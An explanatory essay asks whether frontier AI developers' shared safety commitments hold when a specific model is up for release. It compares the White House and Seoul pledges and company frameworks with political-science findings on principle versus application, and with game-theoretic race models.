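# Do AI Developers' Shared Safety Commitments Hold When a Particular Model Is to Be Released?

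## What did the developers agree on, and what would test it?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In late 2026 the leading ones are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; and Google, whose DeepMind division makes Gemini. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

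Since 2023, most of the American developers and several elsewhere have made similar public promises to test models for dangerous abilities, publish what they find and, in extreme cases, withhold a model. A shared commitment is a promise or principle that several developers have publicly accepted. Most of these commitments are voluntary, although California and the EU have since written parts of them into law. Each company applies the commitments to its own models.

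### From internal use to published weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that it uses to turn a user's input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. When deciding on a release, a developer therefore decides who can use the model and whether they get the weights or only the outputs.

Companies usually widen access to a model in stages. Staff first use it inside the company. The company may then offer it to selected outsiders, such as testers or vetted customers, before selling it generally through an app or an API, which lets other firms' software send requests to the model. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further for their own purposes. The widest step is to publish the weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and DeepSeek did with R1. Companies can stop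 at any stage, and many never publish weights.

The last step is the only one that nobody can undo. A company that hosts its own model can patch it, cut off a user or withdraw it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that once the weights are public, copies survive even if the hosting sites delete theirs, and users with some skill can remove the safeguards.

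A promise that covers only public release leaves out the risks of internal use, which are easy to overlook because no customer is involved. Thieves can steal a model that only staff use, and the model can do damage with the access that staff give it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and calls for stronger safeguards "across all stages of the training process".

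### What the companies signed

President Joe Biden convened seven companies at the White House in July 2023, according to the announcement archived in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists their eight promises. The companies would red-team their models, meaning people would attack them to find flaws, and would publish reports on what the models can and cannot do. They would protect unreleased weights, share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws and help users recognise AI-made sound and images. The other two promises concern research on societal risks and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

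Some commitments are worded more strongly than others. The companies "commit to" red-teaming, and an outsider can at least check whether a report exists. They "work toward" information sharing and "invest in" security, though the security section adds specifics, such as limiting access to model weights to staff whose jobs require it. Promises that mention particular models cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which in July 2023 meant stronger than GPT-4 or Claude 2. The companies intended the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Fortune (2023) noted at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

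The main gap for a release decision is that none of the eight promises covers what a company must do when a test finds a danger. The preamble includes a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public", but a company could red-team a model, find something alarming, publish the finding and sell the model anyway without breaking any numbered promise.

The next agreement filled that gap, at least on paper. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. All seven White House companies signed, as did nine others, including xAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and China's Zhipu.ai. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the sixteen. Bengio and colleagues record that seventeen Chinese companies made their own pledges through an industry alliance in December 2024.

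In AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the Seoul signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". A threshold is the level of ability or risk at which a company's rules require it to act. The signatories also agreed to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and to publish all this in a safety framework before the following summit in France. The strongest commitment in either agreement is their promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below the thresholds. The word "develop" extends the promise to training, before any customer sees the model. The promise makes no exception for a company whose rival has already released something just as dangerous.

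The text leaves each company to define almost all the key terms in that sentence. It has no figure or test for "severe", "intolerable" or "adequately mitigated". A signatory sets its own thresholds, measures its own model against them and judges its own mitigations, with input from its home government "as appropriate". Governments had no shared risk thresholds to offer either. According to the UK government, 27 nations first agreed to develop them at the same summit.

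The signatories agreed to explain how they chose their thresholds and to give specific examples of intolerable situations. Outsiders were also supposed to have something to check: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." But a company may withhold commercially sensitive details if the harm from disclosing them would be out of proportion to the benefit to society, and it need only explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in checking its conduct. The signatories' approaches also "may evolve in the future", provided the companies publish their reasons. This clause covers all eight paragraphs of the commitments, including the promise to hold a model back. Read literally, the Seoul text lets a signatory loosen its own rule for holding back a model if it publishes its reasons.

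### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, when the evaluation group METR compared them clause by clause in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most rely on what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments, in which the company commits to applying a certain safeguard if a model shows a certain ability.

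OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers dangerous abilities such as helping a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, to create a known biological weapon. OpenAI tracks this ability because it could lead to "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

The test covers five stages of making such a weapon, from the first idea to release, with questions written by experts on topics such as fixing problems in the laboratory. OpenAI's staff aim to run its tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software available, since a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals. They decide in advance which score will count as a warning. If they need more evidence, they can order deeper studies, such as attacks by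 human experts or laboratory trials.

OpenAI calls the threshold "High". A model reaches it by giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning real help beyond what they could have got from the tools available in 2021. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether a model has reached it, weighing the test score with all the other evidence to make what the company calls a "holistic judgment".

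Above that threshold, OpenAI must protect the weights from theft and have safeguards against misuse in place before it lets outsiders use the model. The safeguards might include training the model to refuse, monitoring what users ask for, or restricting access to people the company trusts. The advisory group judges whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and may reject the group's advice. A committee of the board oversees the process. The company also promises to publish its test results and its reasons for deploying. Developers usually put such material in a system card, the safety report on a particular model.

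A higher level, "Critical", covers abilities such as helping an expert devise a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones. At that level, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in cyberattack for a coming model, Astra.

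The safeguards these rules require also depend on the stage of release. For a model with High biological ability, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment, so staff may use the model before those safeguards are in place. For cyberattack ability at the same level, OpenAI also requires safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully before large-scale internal use.

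Other companies fill in the same outline differently. The table compares what five more companies say about biological weapons. Anthropic's row follows the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the other rows use the wording METR collected in December 2025.

| Developer | Where the line falls | What the company undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use such weapons | Maintain or improve its existing filters, vetted access and security |
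| Google DeepMind | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Deploy externally only after an internal body accepts the written case for safety |
| Meta | The model gives "significant uplift" towards a catastrophic scenario | Withhold release and reduce the risk to moderate |
| Microsoft | The model gives "meaningful uplift" to a person of medium skill | Reduce the risk to medium, or pause development and deployment |
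| xAI | The model answers at least 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions | Deploy only below that rate |

Several of these companies have the same sort of person in mind, but one model could cross the threshold at one company and stay below it at another, because "significant" and "meaningful" have no agreed measure. xAI does give a number, but it is based on how often the model answers, so it measures the safeguard more than the model's underlying ability. A model with very dangerous knowledge passes if it refuses often enough.

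The frameworks also differ on the Seoul text's central promise. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve and for halting development in eight. It listed Cohere, one of the original signatories, under neither. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that most companies qualify major steps, such as a pause, with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate".

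A fair argument for allowing this discretion is that nobody has long experience of measuring these dangers, so a numerical threshold set in 2024 might have covered the wrong capability. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds on these grounds, saying they offer "important flexibility" while understanding of risk assessment is still at an early stage. But the company keeps the same flexibility when a finished model is awaiting release.

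Some frameworks also take rivals' actions into account. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally capable model without comparable protection, but only if it publicly admits the change, finds that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations unilaterally. Both companies can point to a real problem, since a lone developer that stops does not stop the others, but the Seoul promise did not depend on what rivals do.

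### When a promise is put to the test

A commitment is stable if a company keeps it even when doing so has a serious downside, such as losing sales or a large contract, or giving a rival a head start. A promise to hold back dangerous models is easy to keep for a company that has none, because it only has to pay for the testing and write the report before launching as planned.

For some years, developers' rules on dangerous abilities hardly ever constrained a launch. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that until then "our models' own limitations" had given it confidence that the models were safe to deploy in the areas its framework tracked. Good conduct from that period is therefore weak evidence that the commitments are stable. The rules began to constrain launches later in 2025, when several developers could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons and added safeguards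 before releasing them, as Bengio and colleagues report.

When a promise becomes hard to keep, a company can keep it anyway, or the commitment can fail in one of three ways. For example, an invented developer, Halden, has this rule: "We will not release a model above our biological threshold until outside testers have spent thirty days attacking its safeguards." Halden's new model is above the threshold, and on the tenth day of testing, a competitor launches a similar model.

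- **Violation** means acting against a commitment while its text still applies. Halden puts the model on sale on day twelve and leaves the rule on its website.
- **Reinterpretation** means keeping the text but reading it so that the planned action is allowed. On day twelve Halden opens the model to two million subscribers as a "research preview", and its lawyers take the view that a preview is not a release.
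- **Revision** means changing the text so that the planned action is allowed. On day eleven Halden replaces "thirty" with "ten", explains that testers find most flaws in the first week, and goes on sale the next day.

In all three cases, the public faces the same model on the same date, with eighteen days of testing missing. Only the violation leaves an open contradiction between Halden's written rule and its actions, which anyone can spot by checking the dates against the rule.

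Halden never defined "release", so a critic who objects to the preview has to argue about what the word means. Vaguer terms are even harder to contest. Whether a model's help is "meaningful" depends on test results that the company holds and may publish only in part, so outsiders may not even learn that the company could have interpreted the term differently.

After the revision, Halden fully complies with its rule, so a reader who visits its website on day twelve sees no violation. To see the problem, the reader needs the old version, the date of the change and some idea of what Halden knew about its model by then. Even this may not settle whether the change was justified, because Halden may have learned that ten days is enough. Stelling and colleagues write that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening in the actual frameworks without a log of changes and the reasons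 for them. Timing helps a little, because a company that shortens a test when it has no model waiting has less to gain from the change than Halden did on day eleven.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month interval ended. It had also replaced some of the tasks that the policy specified for testing a model's autonomy without first amending the policy, which the ambiguous text arguably required it to do. Anthropic judged that none of this had put safety at more than minimal risk. The new version of the policy resolved the ambiguity and extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. Anthropic's reason for the extension, that the extra days had produced better tests, is sensible. But the report of the late test, the reading of the ambiguous rule and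 the judgement of the risk all come from Anthropic, and an outsider would have had trouble finding the three-day lapse without its account.

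## What happens when people who share a principle must apply it?

The Seoul signatories agreed that some risks are intolerable and left each company to decide which models pose them. Political scientists have studied similar situations among voters and politicians since the 1950s. They have found that many people who accept a broad principle go against it when they decide a specific case that it seems to settle.

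### What voters in two university towns agreed on

In the 1950s many political theorists held that a democracy needs near-universal agreement on its fundamentals. Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, tested whether Americans had such agreement. They randomly sampled one per cent of the registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Both were university towns with unusually many educated voters, which favoured the theorists.

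The interviewers put five general statements to these voters: democracy is the best form of government, public officials should be elected by majority vote, every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy, people in the minority should be free to criticise majority decisions, and they should be free to try to win others over. Between 94.7 and 98.0 per cent agreed with each one.

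The voters also answered ten questions about particular situations. For each, Prothro and Grigg worked out which answer the general statements required.

| Proposition (in a city like the voter's own) | Answer the principles require | Where most voters gave the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only well-informed people should vote in a referendum | No | Tallahassee |
| Only taxpayers should vote on tax-supported projects | No | Both towns |
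| White people should keep a legally elected Black mayor out of office | No | Neither |
| People should keep a legally elected Communist mayor out of office | No | Both towns |
| The American Medical Association may try to get doctors to vote as a bloc | Yes | Both towns |
| A person may give a speech against churches and religion | Yes | Neither |
| A person may give a speech for government ownership of big industries | Yes | Neither |
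| A Communist may give a speech for Communism | Yes | Tallahassee |
| A Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor | No | Neither |
| A Communist should not be allowed to run for mayor | No | Both towns |

Agreement stayed below 90 per cent on all ten. On six of them, voters in both towns were closer to an even split than to unanimity.

Some of this is disagreement between voters, but many voters must also have contradicted themselves. At least 94.7 per cent said that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, and more than half would have let only taxpayers vote on tax-supported projects, so more than four in ten must have held both views.

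Prothro and Grigg expected to find a real consensus at least among the highly educated. These voters gave the answer the principle required more often than the less educated on every question, even after the researchers allowed for town and income. But their agreement reached 90 per cent on only three of the ten questions in Ann Arbor and on none in Tallahassee. On the taxpayers' referendum, 81.5 per cent of them in Tallahassee and 75.8 per cent in Ann Arbor went against the principle.

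The political theorist Joseph Femia (1979), in *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*, called the questionnaire carelessly constructed and tied to a narrow idea of democracy. His criticism is fair for some items. A voter who believes in equal influence could reasonably object to a medical lobby that organises doctors into a bloc, yet the scoring counts that objection as undemocratic. His criticism applies less well to the taxpayer question. If every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, then citizens who pay no tax should have a vote. Prothro and Grigg allowed that restricting the vote might still be good policy, but argued that nobody can consistently hold both that view and the unqualified principle.

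Prothro and Grigg's most interesting result is that white residents of Tallahassee acted more democratically than the survey answers suggested. In the Tallahassee sample, 42.0 per cent said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. Yet a Black candidate had actively campaigned for mayor a few months before the survey, and white residents had made no effort to obstruct the campaign. Prothro and Grigg attributed this partly to apathy, since most people with undemocratic opinions never act on them. They also thought that residents might have obstructed the campaign if local leaders had encouraged it, as happened over school desegregation in Little Rock, Arkansas.

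### Are leaders more faithful to their principles?

The political scientist Herbert McClosky thought that leaders hold to principles better than other people do. His 1964 study compared politically active Americans with the general public. According to the lecture slides *The original democracy scale and its re-application*, he found overwhelming support in both groups for abstract principles and much less for applying them in specific cases, but the active group was more consistent. Femia quotes McClosky calling such people "the major repositories of the public conscience". In 1983 he and Alida Brill added that politicians understand better than the public which values are reasonable.

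If this view, known as democratic elitism, held for AI, we would expect the people who run frontier developers to be the most reliable in applying the rules, because they know more about the dangers than almost anyone.

Sniderman, Fletcher, Russell and colleagues (1991), in *The Fallacy of Democratic Elitism*, objected that McClosky had compared the wrong groups by treating leaders as one body, when in practice they compete for power. In large surveys in Canada and the United States, Sniderman and colleagues found that rival groups of leaders differed more from one another over civil liberties than leaders as a whole differed from citizens. The average leader's view therefore matters less than which leaders win. This is a reason to look at each AI company separately rather than rely on what "the industry" believes.

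None of these surveys required a leader to give anything up. In *Elitism versus Populism* (2025), the political scientist Curtis Bram set out to add that requirement. The first chapter, "Use My Words against Me", takes its title from the Republican senator Lindsey Graham. In 2016 Graham opposed filling a Supreme Court seat in an election year and invited critics to quote him if a Republican president ever faced the same choice. When that happened in 2020, Graham backed the nominee. Joe Biden also argued against election-year nominations in 1992, supported one in 2016 and denounced one in 2020. Both men said that the situations differed, and there are respectable arguments on each side. Observers could spot the reversals only because nearly identical circumstances recurred by chance.

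Bram's experiments produce that recurrence on purpose. The analysis of five of them covers about 300 state legislators, 900 local officials and 1,800 members of the public, all Democrats or Republicans. In one scenario, lawmakers in another state want to let the governor appoint every member of the currently bipartisan committee that draws voting districts. Some participants, chosen at random, learned that the lawmakers and the governor belonged to their own party. The rest read the same proposal with no party named. Other scenarios concerned approving judges in batches, which makes it harder for the minority to object, and changing local elections and governing boards.

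Bram scored support from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Among state legislators, the average rose from 0.34 with no party named to 0.46 when their own party stood to gain. Among the public, it rose from 0.44 to 0.56. Local officials shifted the most, by about 0.17. Politicians therefore shifted at least as much as voters, and Democrats about as much as Republicans. But even when the scheme would help their party, the average legislator still leaned slightly against it.

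The other two experiments tested how much people would put up with to win. Participants chose between pairs of imagined futures, each with its own election results, pay changes and election law. The mildest law was a non-binding cap on campaign volunteers, and the harshest banned every opposing candidate from running for any office in the state. Bram calculated how much each feature changed the chance that people would pick a future containing it.

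| Feature of the imagined future | Local officials | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Own party wins the presidency and Congress | +57 points | +34 points |
| State bans all opposing candidates | −20 points | −8 points |

When a future combined the total ban with a total victory, local officials chose it 65 per cent of the time. As Bram cautions, this result is less bleak than it sounds, because the alternative usually contained a milder undemocratic law too, and officials may have assumed that the courts would strike down so extreme a ban. Few of the politicians invited took part (3.7 per cent of local officials in the first survey and 5.4 per cent of state legislators), and those who did may not be typical. The first set of experiments is a better guide, because the proposals were realistic and only the beneficiary changed.

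### Why the gap opens

People who share a principle may not apply it consistently, partly because they can agree with a general statement without giving anything up. In 2024 Bram asked local officials and the public three of McClosky and Brill's old questions, including whether a majority has a duty to respect the rights of the minority. Overwhelming majorities of both groups backed minority rights, the officials more than the public. Yet similar officials had become much more supportive of a curb on the minority once it helped their own party. Politicians also know which answer people expect of them, so their abstract answers may be less informative than a voter's. The same applies to a company that signs a safety pledge in front of ministers and the press.

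Principles can also conflict. Prothro and Grigg inferred that people who would silence a Communist were reacting against Communism, not against free speech in general. Someone who thought that Communists would abolish elections might have silenced them to protect democracy. Sniderman later argued that such mismatches need not be hypocritical, because people often have several conflicting considerations. An AI developer may likewise accept that a model's skill at cyberattack is dangerous and still believe that defenders need the model soon, to find flaws before attackers do.

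Bram's first design best isolates group interest as an explanation. The proposed rule and any principles bearing on it are the same in both versions, so vague wording or a conflict of principles cannot easily account for the shift. Bram concedes that the shift could still be innocent, since people may trust their own party to propose better policies. An AI company's staff may likewise trust their own safeguards more than a rival's. Group interest also does not explain why Prothro and Grigg's most educated voters were the most opposed to limiting referendums to the well-informed, although they had the least to lose from it.

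Finally, a principle may be so vague that the people who share it never agreed on much. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for cases where people accept a general principle without agreeing on what it entails in particular cases. His example, in a passage quoted by the Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), is that people know murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. Neither side is betraying the principle, and two Seoul signatories that disagree about whether a risk is "severe" may likewise both be sincere.

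The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. A precise threshold fixes vague wording, but a company with a strong enough interest can still ignore or rewrite the threshold. When two principles conflict, a precise rule may even do harm if its drafters overlooked one of them. Stronger consequences for breaking a promise help when a company has an interest in breaking it, but they do little when companies sincerely disagree about what they promised.

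### Which agreements last

People who share a principle won't inevitably disagree about how to apply it. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) describes how people in legal disputes often agree on the outcome of a case, and on a fairly narrow reason for it, while disagreeing about the underlying theory. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) argues that agreement on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" makes it possible to write a constitution, and that agreement on particular doctrines and practices makes it possible to live under one.

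The Seoul commitments resemble the constitution-writing stage. Companies from several countries signed one text, which they might not have done if it had set a precise biological threshold. But by Sunstein's account, they would also need agreed practices to settle actual cases. Developers that disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe could still agree, for different reasons, that outsiders should attack a model's safeguards for thirty days before its release, as in the invented Halden rule. However, narrow agreements can fail to cover a new kind of model.

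Rivals have also made agreements that changed how they competed. In *Elite Settlements*, Burton and Higley (1987) studied broad compromises between leaders who had been fighting one another, politically or in war, in England in 1688–89, Sweden in 1809, Colombia in 1957–58 and Venezuela in 1958. In *Democratic Transitions and Democratic Breakdowns*, Higley and Burton (1988) argue that national leaders are normally disunited and that stable democracy depends heavily on overcoming this disunity.

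Such settlements are rare and depend on conditions that are hard to meet. In *Mexico's elite settlement*, the historian Alan Knight (2012) lists recent conflict that was damaging but inconclusive, and perhaps a major crisis. The top leaders then negotiate quickly, face to face and partly in secret, with considerable freedom from pressure by their followers.

Frontier developers meet some of these conditions. There are few enough of them that their chief executives could all meet in person. But their rivalry has mostly brought them investment and customers, so they lack the shared experience of ruinous conflict that made compromise attractive to the leaders in those cases. Chief executives also answer to investors, and an agreement among the current developers would not bind the next company to reach the frontier.

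Burton and Higley define an elite settlement as a compromise that results in political stability, so their four cases are successes by definition. The cases show that bitter rivals can reach a lasting agreement, but not how often rivals tried and failed.

### Companies are not voters

Companies' safety commitments should probably hold better than survey answers do. Companies have lawyers who read the text, staff who carry out the tests, and reputations that suffer if they are caught breaking a commitment. A developer can also anticipate a release decision for months, whereas a voter in Ann Arbor had probably never thought about a taxpayers' referendum before the interviewer asked.

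Other differences point the opposite way. The voters could not edit the principle after hearing the hard question, but a company can revise its safety framework when a model is nearly finished. The company also runs many of the tests that determine whether the principle applies, and it may have billions of dollars at stake in the answer. Bram's legislators shifted even though they had nothing to gain from a redistricting scheme in an imaginary statehouse. It is hard to say what the combined effect of these differences is, so the 12 or 17 points are not a reliable estimate for companies.

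Also, a company's safety staff may read a rule strictly while its sales staff read it loosely. The decision then depends on who has the final say, which surveys of individuals cannot measure.

In Tallahassee, people's conduct was better than their stated opinions because keeping the candidate off the ballot would have taken effort and nobody organised it, so inaction upheld the principle. At an AI company, inaction often undermines the principle, because once a model has a launch date, waiting customers and a marketing plan, somebody has to step in to stop it. A safety framework can change this by forbidding release until a named body has approved the safety case, as Google DeepMind's does for external deployment. The model is then held back by default, unless someone with authority overrides the rule.

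### What to expect from developers

If developers behave at all like the people in these studies, their agreement on broad principles should be a poor guide to how they will decide a particular case. Nearly every company will endorse testing for dangerous abilities, but they will disagree about whether a given model is too dangerous, and they should disagree most where the commitments are vague. Expertise should reduce this disagreement without eliminating it, as education did in Ann Arbor and Tallahassee.

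Companies can also be expected to judge their own models more leniently than their rivals'. This prediction is the closest match to Bram's experiments, and outsiders could check it. Suppose a developer criticises a competitor for releasing a model with a certain level of ability in biology, then releases its own model with the same ability and similar safeguards. Vague wording in the commitment would not explain the difference, because the developer has already shown how it interprets that wording. If a developer instead applied its strict interpretation to its own model and lost sales as a result, that would be strong evidence against the prediction.

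Companies will probably reinterpret their commitments quietly more often than they openly violate them. In Bram's survey of the public, only a total ban on opposing candidates made people noticeably less likely to choose a future. Banning one or some of them, or restricting their advertising, had no statistically significant effect. If customers, investors and employees react similarly, a company will face little backlash for a small departure from its promise and more for a blatant one. Several small departures could then add up to a large one without provoking much protest at any point.

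The pressure should be greatest when a race is close and rivals look untrustworthy. In Bram's sample, local officials in the most competitive counties shifted by about 19 points when their own party would benefit, while those in the least competitive counties barely moved, although this difference could be due to chance. Officials who expected more of the other party to support curbs on its opponents were also more willing to support such curbs themselves. Both legislators and local officials guessed that about 70 per cent of the other party would support such curbs, well above the share Bram measured. Bram asked for these guesses after showing the scenarios, so the answers about the scenarios may have partly shaped them. But the pattern is plausible for AI companies, each of which may loosen its rules because it expects the others to, a problem that game theorists have studied at length.

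Timing should matter too, because Bram's participants were most even-handed when they did not know which party would gain. A developer is closest to that position before it has a model near the threshold, which is another reason to trust rules written then more than last-minute revisions. By the same reasoning, general statements in favour of restraint, including those company leaders made in September 2026, are weaker evidence of what a company will do than a specific rule it adopted before knowing whose model the rule would stop.

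## Why might a company break a promise it believes in?

Vague wording and conflicting principles explain some of the gap between what people endorse and what they decide. But a company can also break a clear promise that its leaders sincerely support. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which a promise is worth making in advance but keeping it means giving something up when the time comes.

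In January, Halden, the invented developer that promised thirty days of outside testing, wants every developer to do the same, and it has to sign the promise itself to get the others to sign. In June, it has a finished model. The testing is as useful as it was in January, but the others have already signed, so Halden already has much of the benefit of promising, and keeping the promise now means delaying its release.

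### Two developers and one decision

Suppose Halden has a single rival, and each company must either delay its new model for testing or release it now. The numbers below show how much each company values each outcome, counting both profit and its own concern about safety.

| | Rival delays | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Halden delays** | 3 each | Halden 0, rival 5 |
| **Halden releases** | Halden 5, rival 0 | 1 each |

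Both companies do better if they both delay (3 each) than if they both release (1 each). But Halden does better by releasing, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 rather than 3 if the rival delays, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival releases. The same is true for the rival, so both release and get 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise with no penalty for breaking it doesn't change any of the payoffs in the table.

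Real developers face this decision again with each new model, which gives them a reason to keep the agreement. Suppose each company delays until the other breaks the agreement, then releases in every later round. A company that breaks it gains 2 now (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). If companies value each round at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5 times as much as the one before, the future losses are large enough to keep both delaying.

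Managers give little weight to future rounds if they are impatient or short of money, or if they doubt there will be a next round, for example because they expect the next model to determine who wins.

The calculation holds if the rival notices a breach after one round. If the rival takes *k* rounds to notice, the company that breaks the agreement gets 5 in each of those rounds, and the weight raised to the power *k* must be at least 0.5. A third company that never signed can also make the agreement harder to keep by taking customers while the other two wait. If that cuts the value of joint delay from 3 to 2, and the rival still notices after one round, the required weight rises from 0.5 to (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 0.75.

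| Situation | Smallest weight that sustains delay |
|---|---|
| Rival notices a breach after one round | 0.50 |
| Rival notices after two rounds | 0.71 |
| Rival notices after four rounds | 0.84 |
| Rival notices after one round, but an outsider takes customers | 0.75 |

This matters for AI because some breaches are hard to see. Rivals would notice a public launch the same day, but they might not learn for months that a company had cut its testing short or given a model to its own staff too early. Another problem is that the punishment for an unsafe release is more unsafe releases. A high enough weight makes joint delay possible but doesn't guarantee it, because both companies still release if each expects the other to.

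### If both companies would rather wait

Suppose a company that releases alone gets 2.5 instead of 5, perhaps because its leaders are more worried about an accident or because customers distrust an untested model. Halden now prefers to delay if its rival delays, since 3 is more than 2.5, but still prefers to release if its rival releases. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt.

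Halden's choice now depends on the chance, *p*, that it thinks its rival will delay. Delaying is worth 3*p* on average and releasing is worth 2.5*p* + (1 − *p*), so delaying is better if *p* is above two thirds. At an even chance, Halden releases, even though it would prefer to wait if its rival did too, and its rival might have the same preference.

A conditional commitment, a promise that binds a company only if named rivals do the same, works well in this game if the companies can check on each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, it protects a company from being the only one to wait but does not reduce the temptation to be the only one to release.

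Companies that want to reassure each other may hesitate to talk. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that US competition law may deter cooperation on safety, because an agreement between competitors to hold back products can look like a cartel. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to clarify what the law allows.

### Which game are the developers in?

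Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* gives the usual answer in its title. It reports on a 2026 petition in which more than 1,200 employees of AI companies said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. Their claim holds in both games, since a company that delays alone gets 0 in each.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, argues that the incentive to build a superintelligent AI while the other side holds off depends on the chance of disaster. If the chance is small, building alone is attractive and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is large enough, neither side wants to build alone and the game becomes a stag hunt. The threshold is W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss in a disaster. Someone who thinks disaster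 is nine times as bad as winning is good should refuse to build alone once the chance of disaster reaches 10 per cent. If the two are equally large, the threshold is 50 per cent.

The algebra is sound, but the people making the decision supply the values of W and D. One commenter pointed out that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might put a very high value on winning. The essay is also about building superintelligence, and an ordinary release usually carries a much smaller chance of catastrophe. By the essay's logic, that smaller chance makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely.

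A company may also be in both games at once. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing how AI models handle such conflicts, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and adopting safe practices as a stag hunt. Developers might then be able to agree on how to test a model but not on how fast to build the next one.

We can't tell from a company's public support for a joint slowdown which game it is in, because in both games it wants its rival to delay. Its response once the rival has visibly delayed is better evidence, because it would wait too in the assurance game but release in the prisoner's dilemma. It would also help to know how long a company that releases first keeps its new customers, since a lead that vanishes in a few weeks is probably worth closer to 2.5 than to 5. Companies' internal forecasts of the value of a month's lead would be even more useful, but companies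 have little reason to publish them.

### What the race models add

The two-company game treats safety as all or nothing. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets it vary. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its precaution, and the highest score wins. The winner's precaution level is also the chance that its AI is safe, so a winner with a precaution level of 0.8 has a one in five chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0, the team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

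If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, each team weighs the slightly better chance of winning that comes from taking fewer precautions against a slightly higher chance that its win ends in disaster. The two balance when precaution equals μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where μ is the range of possible skill, *e* is the enmity and *n* is the number of teams. With μ at 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a precaution level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, and with five teams it is 80 per cent. If there are two teams and the enmity is only 0.5, both take full precautions and the risk disappears.

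In this example, if the two hostile teams learn how skilled they are, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak, or only just ahead, has more reason to cut corners.

Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with a single winner, so nobody can respond to a breach in the next round. Allowing firms to respond can reverse the conclusion about information. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of the safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

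Their results depend on the level of risk. When the risk is low, the firms cannot sustain pacing (deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it). When the risk is high, pacing can last but constant racing cannot. In between, either can last, much as in the assurance game. In one such example, two evenly matched firms that pace together get 0.40 per unit of current profit, and two that race get about 0.345. But if a firm with a small lead slows down for a while as its rival keeps racing, it gets slightly less than it would by racing too (0.340).

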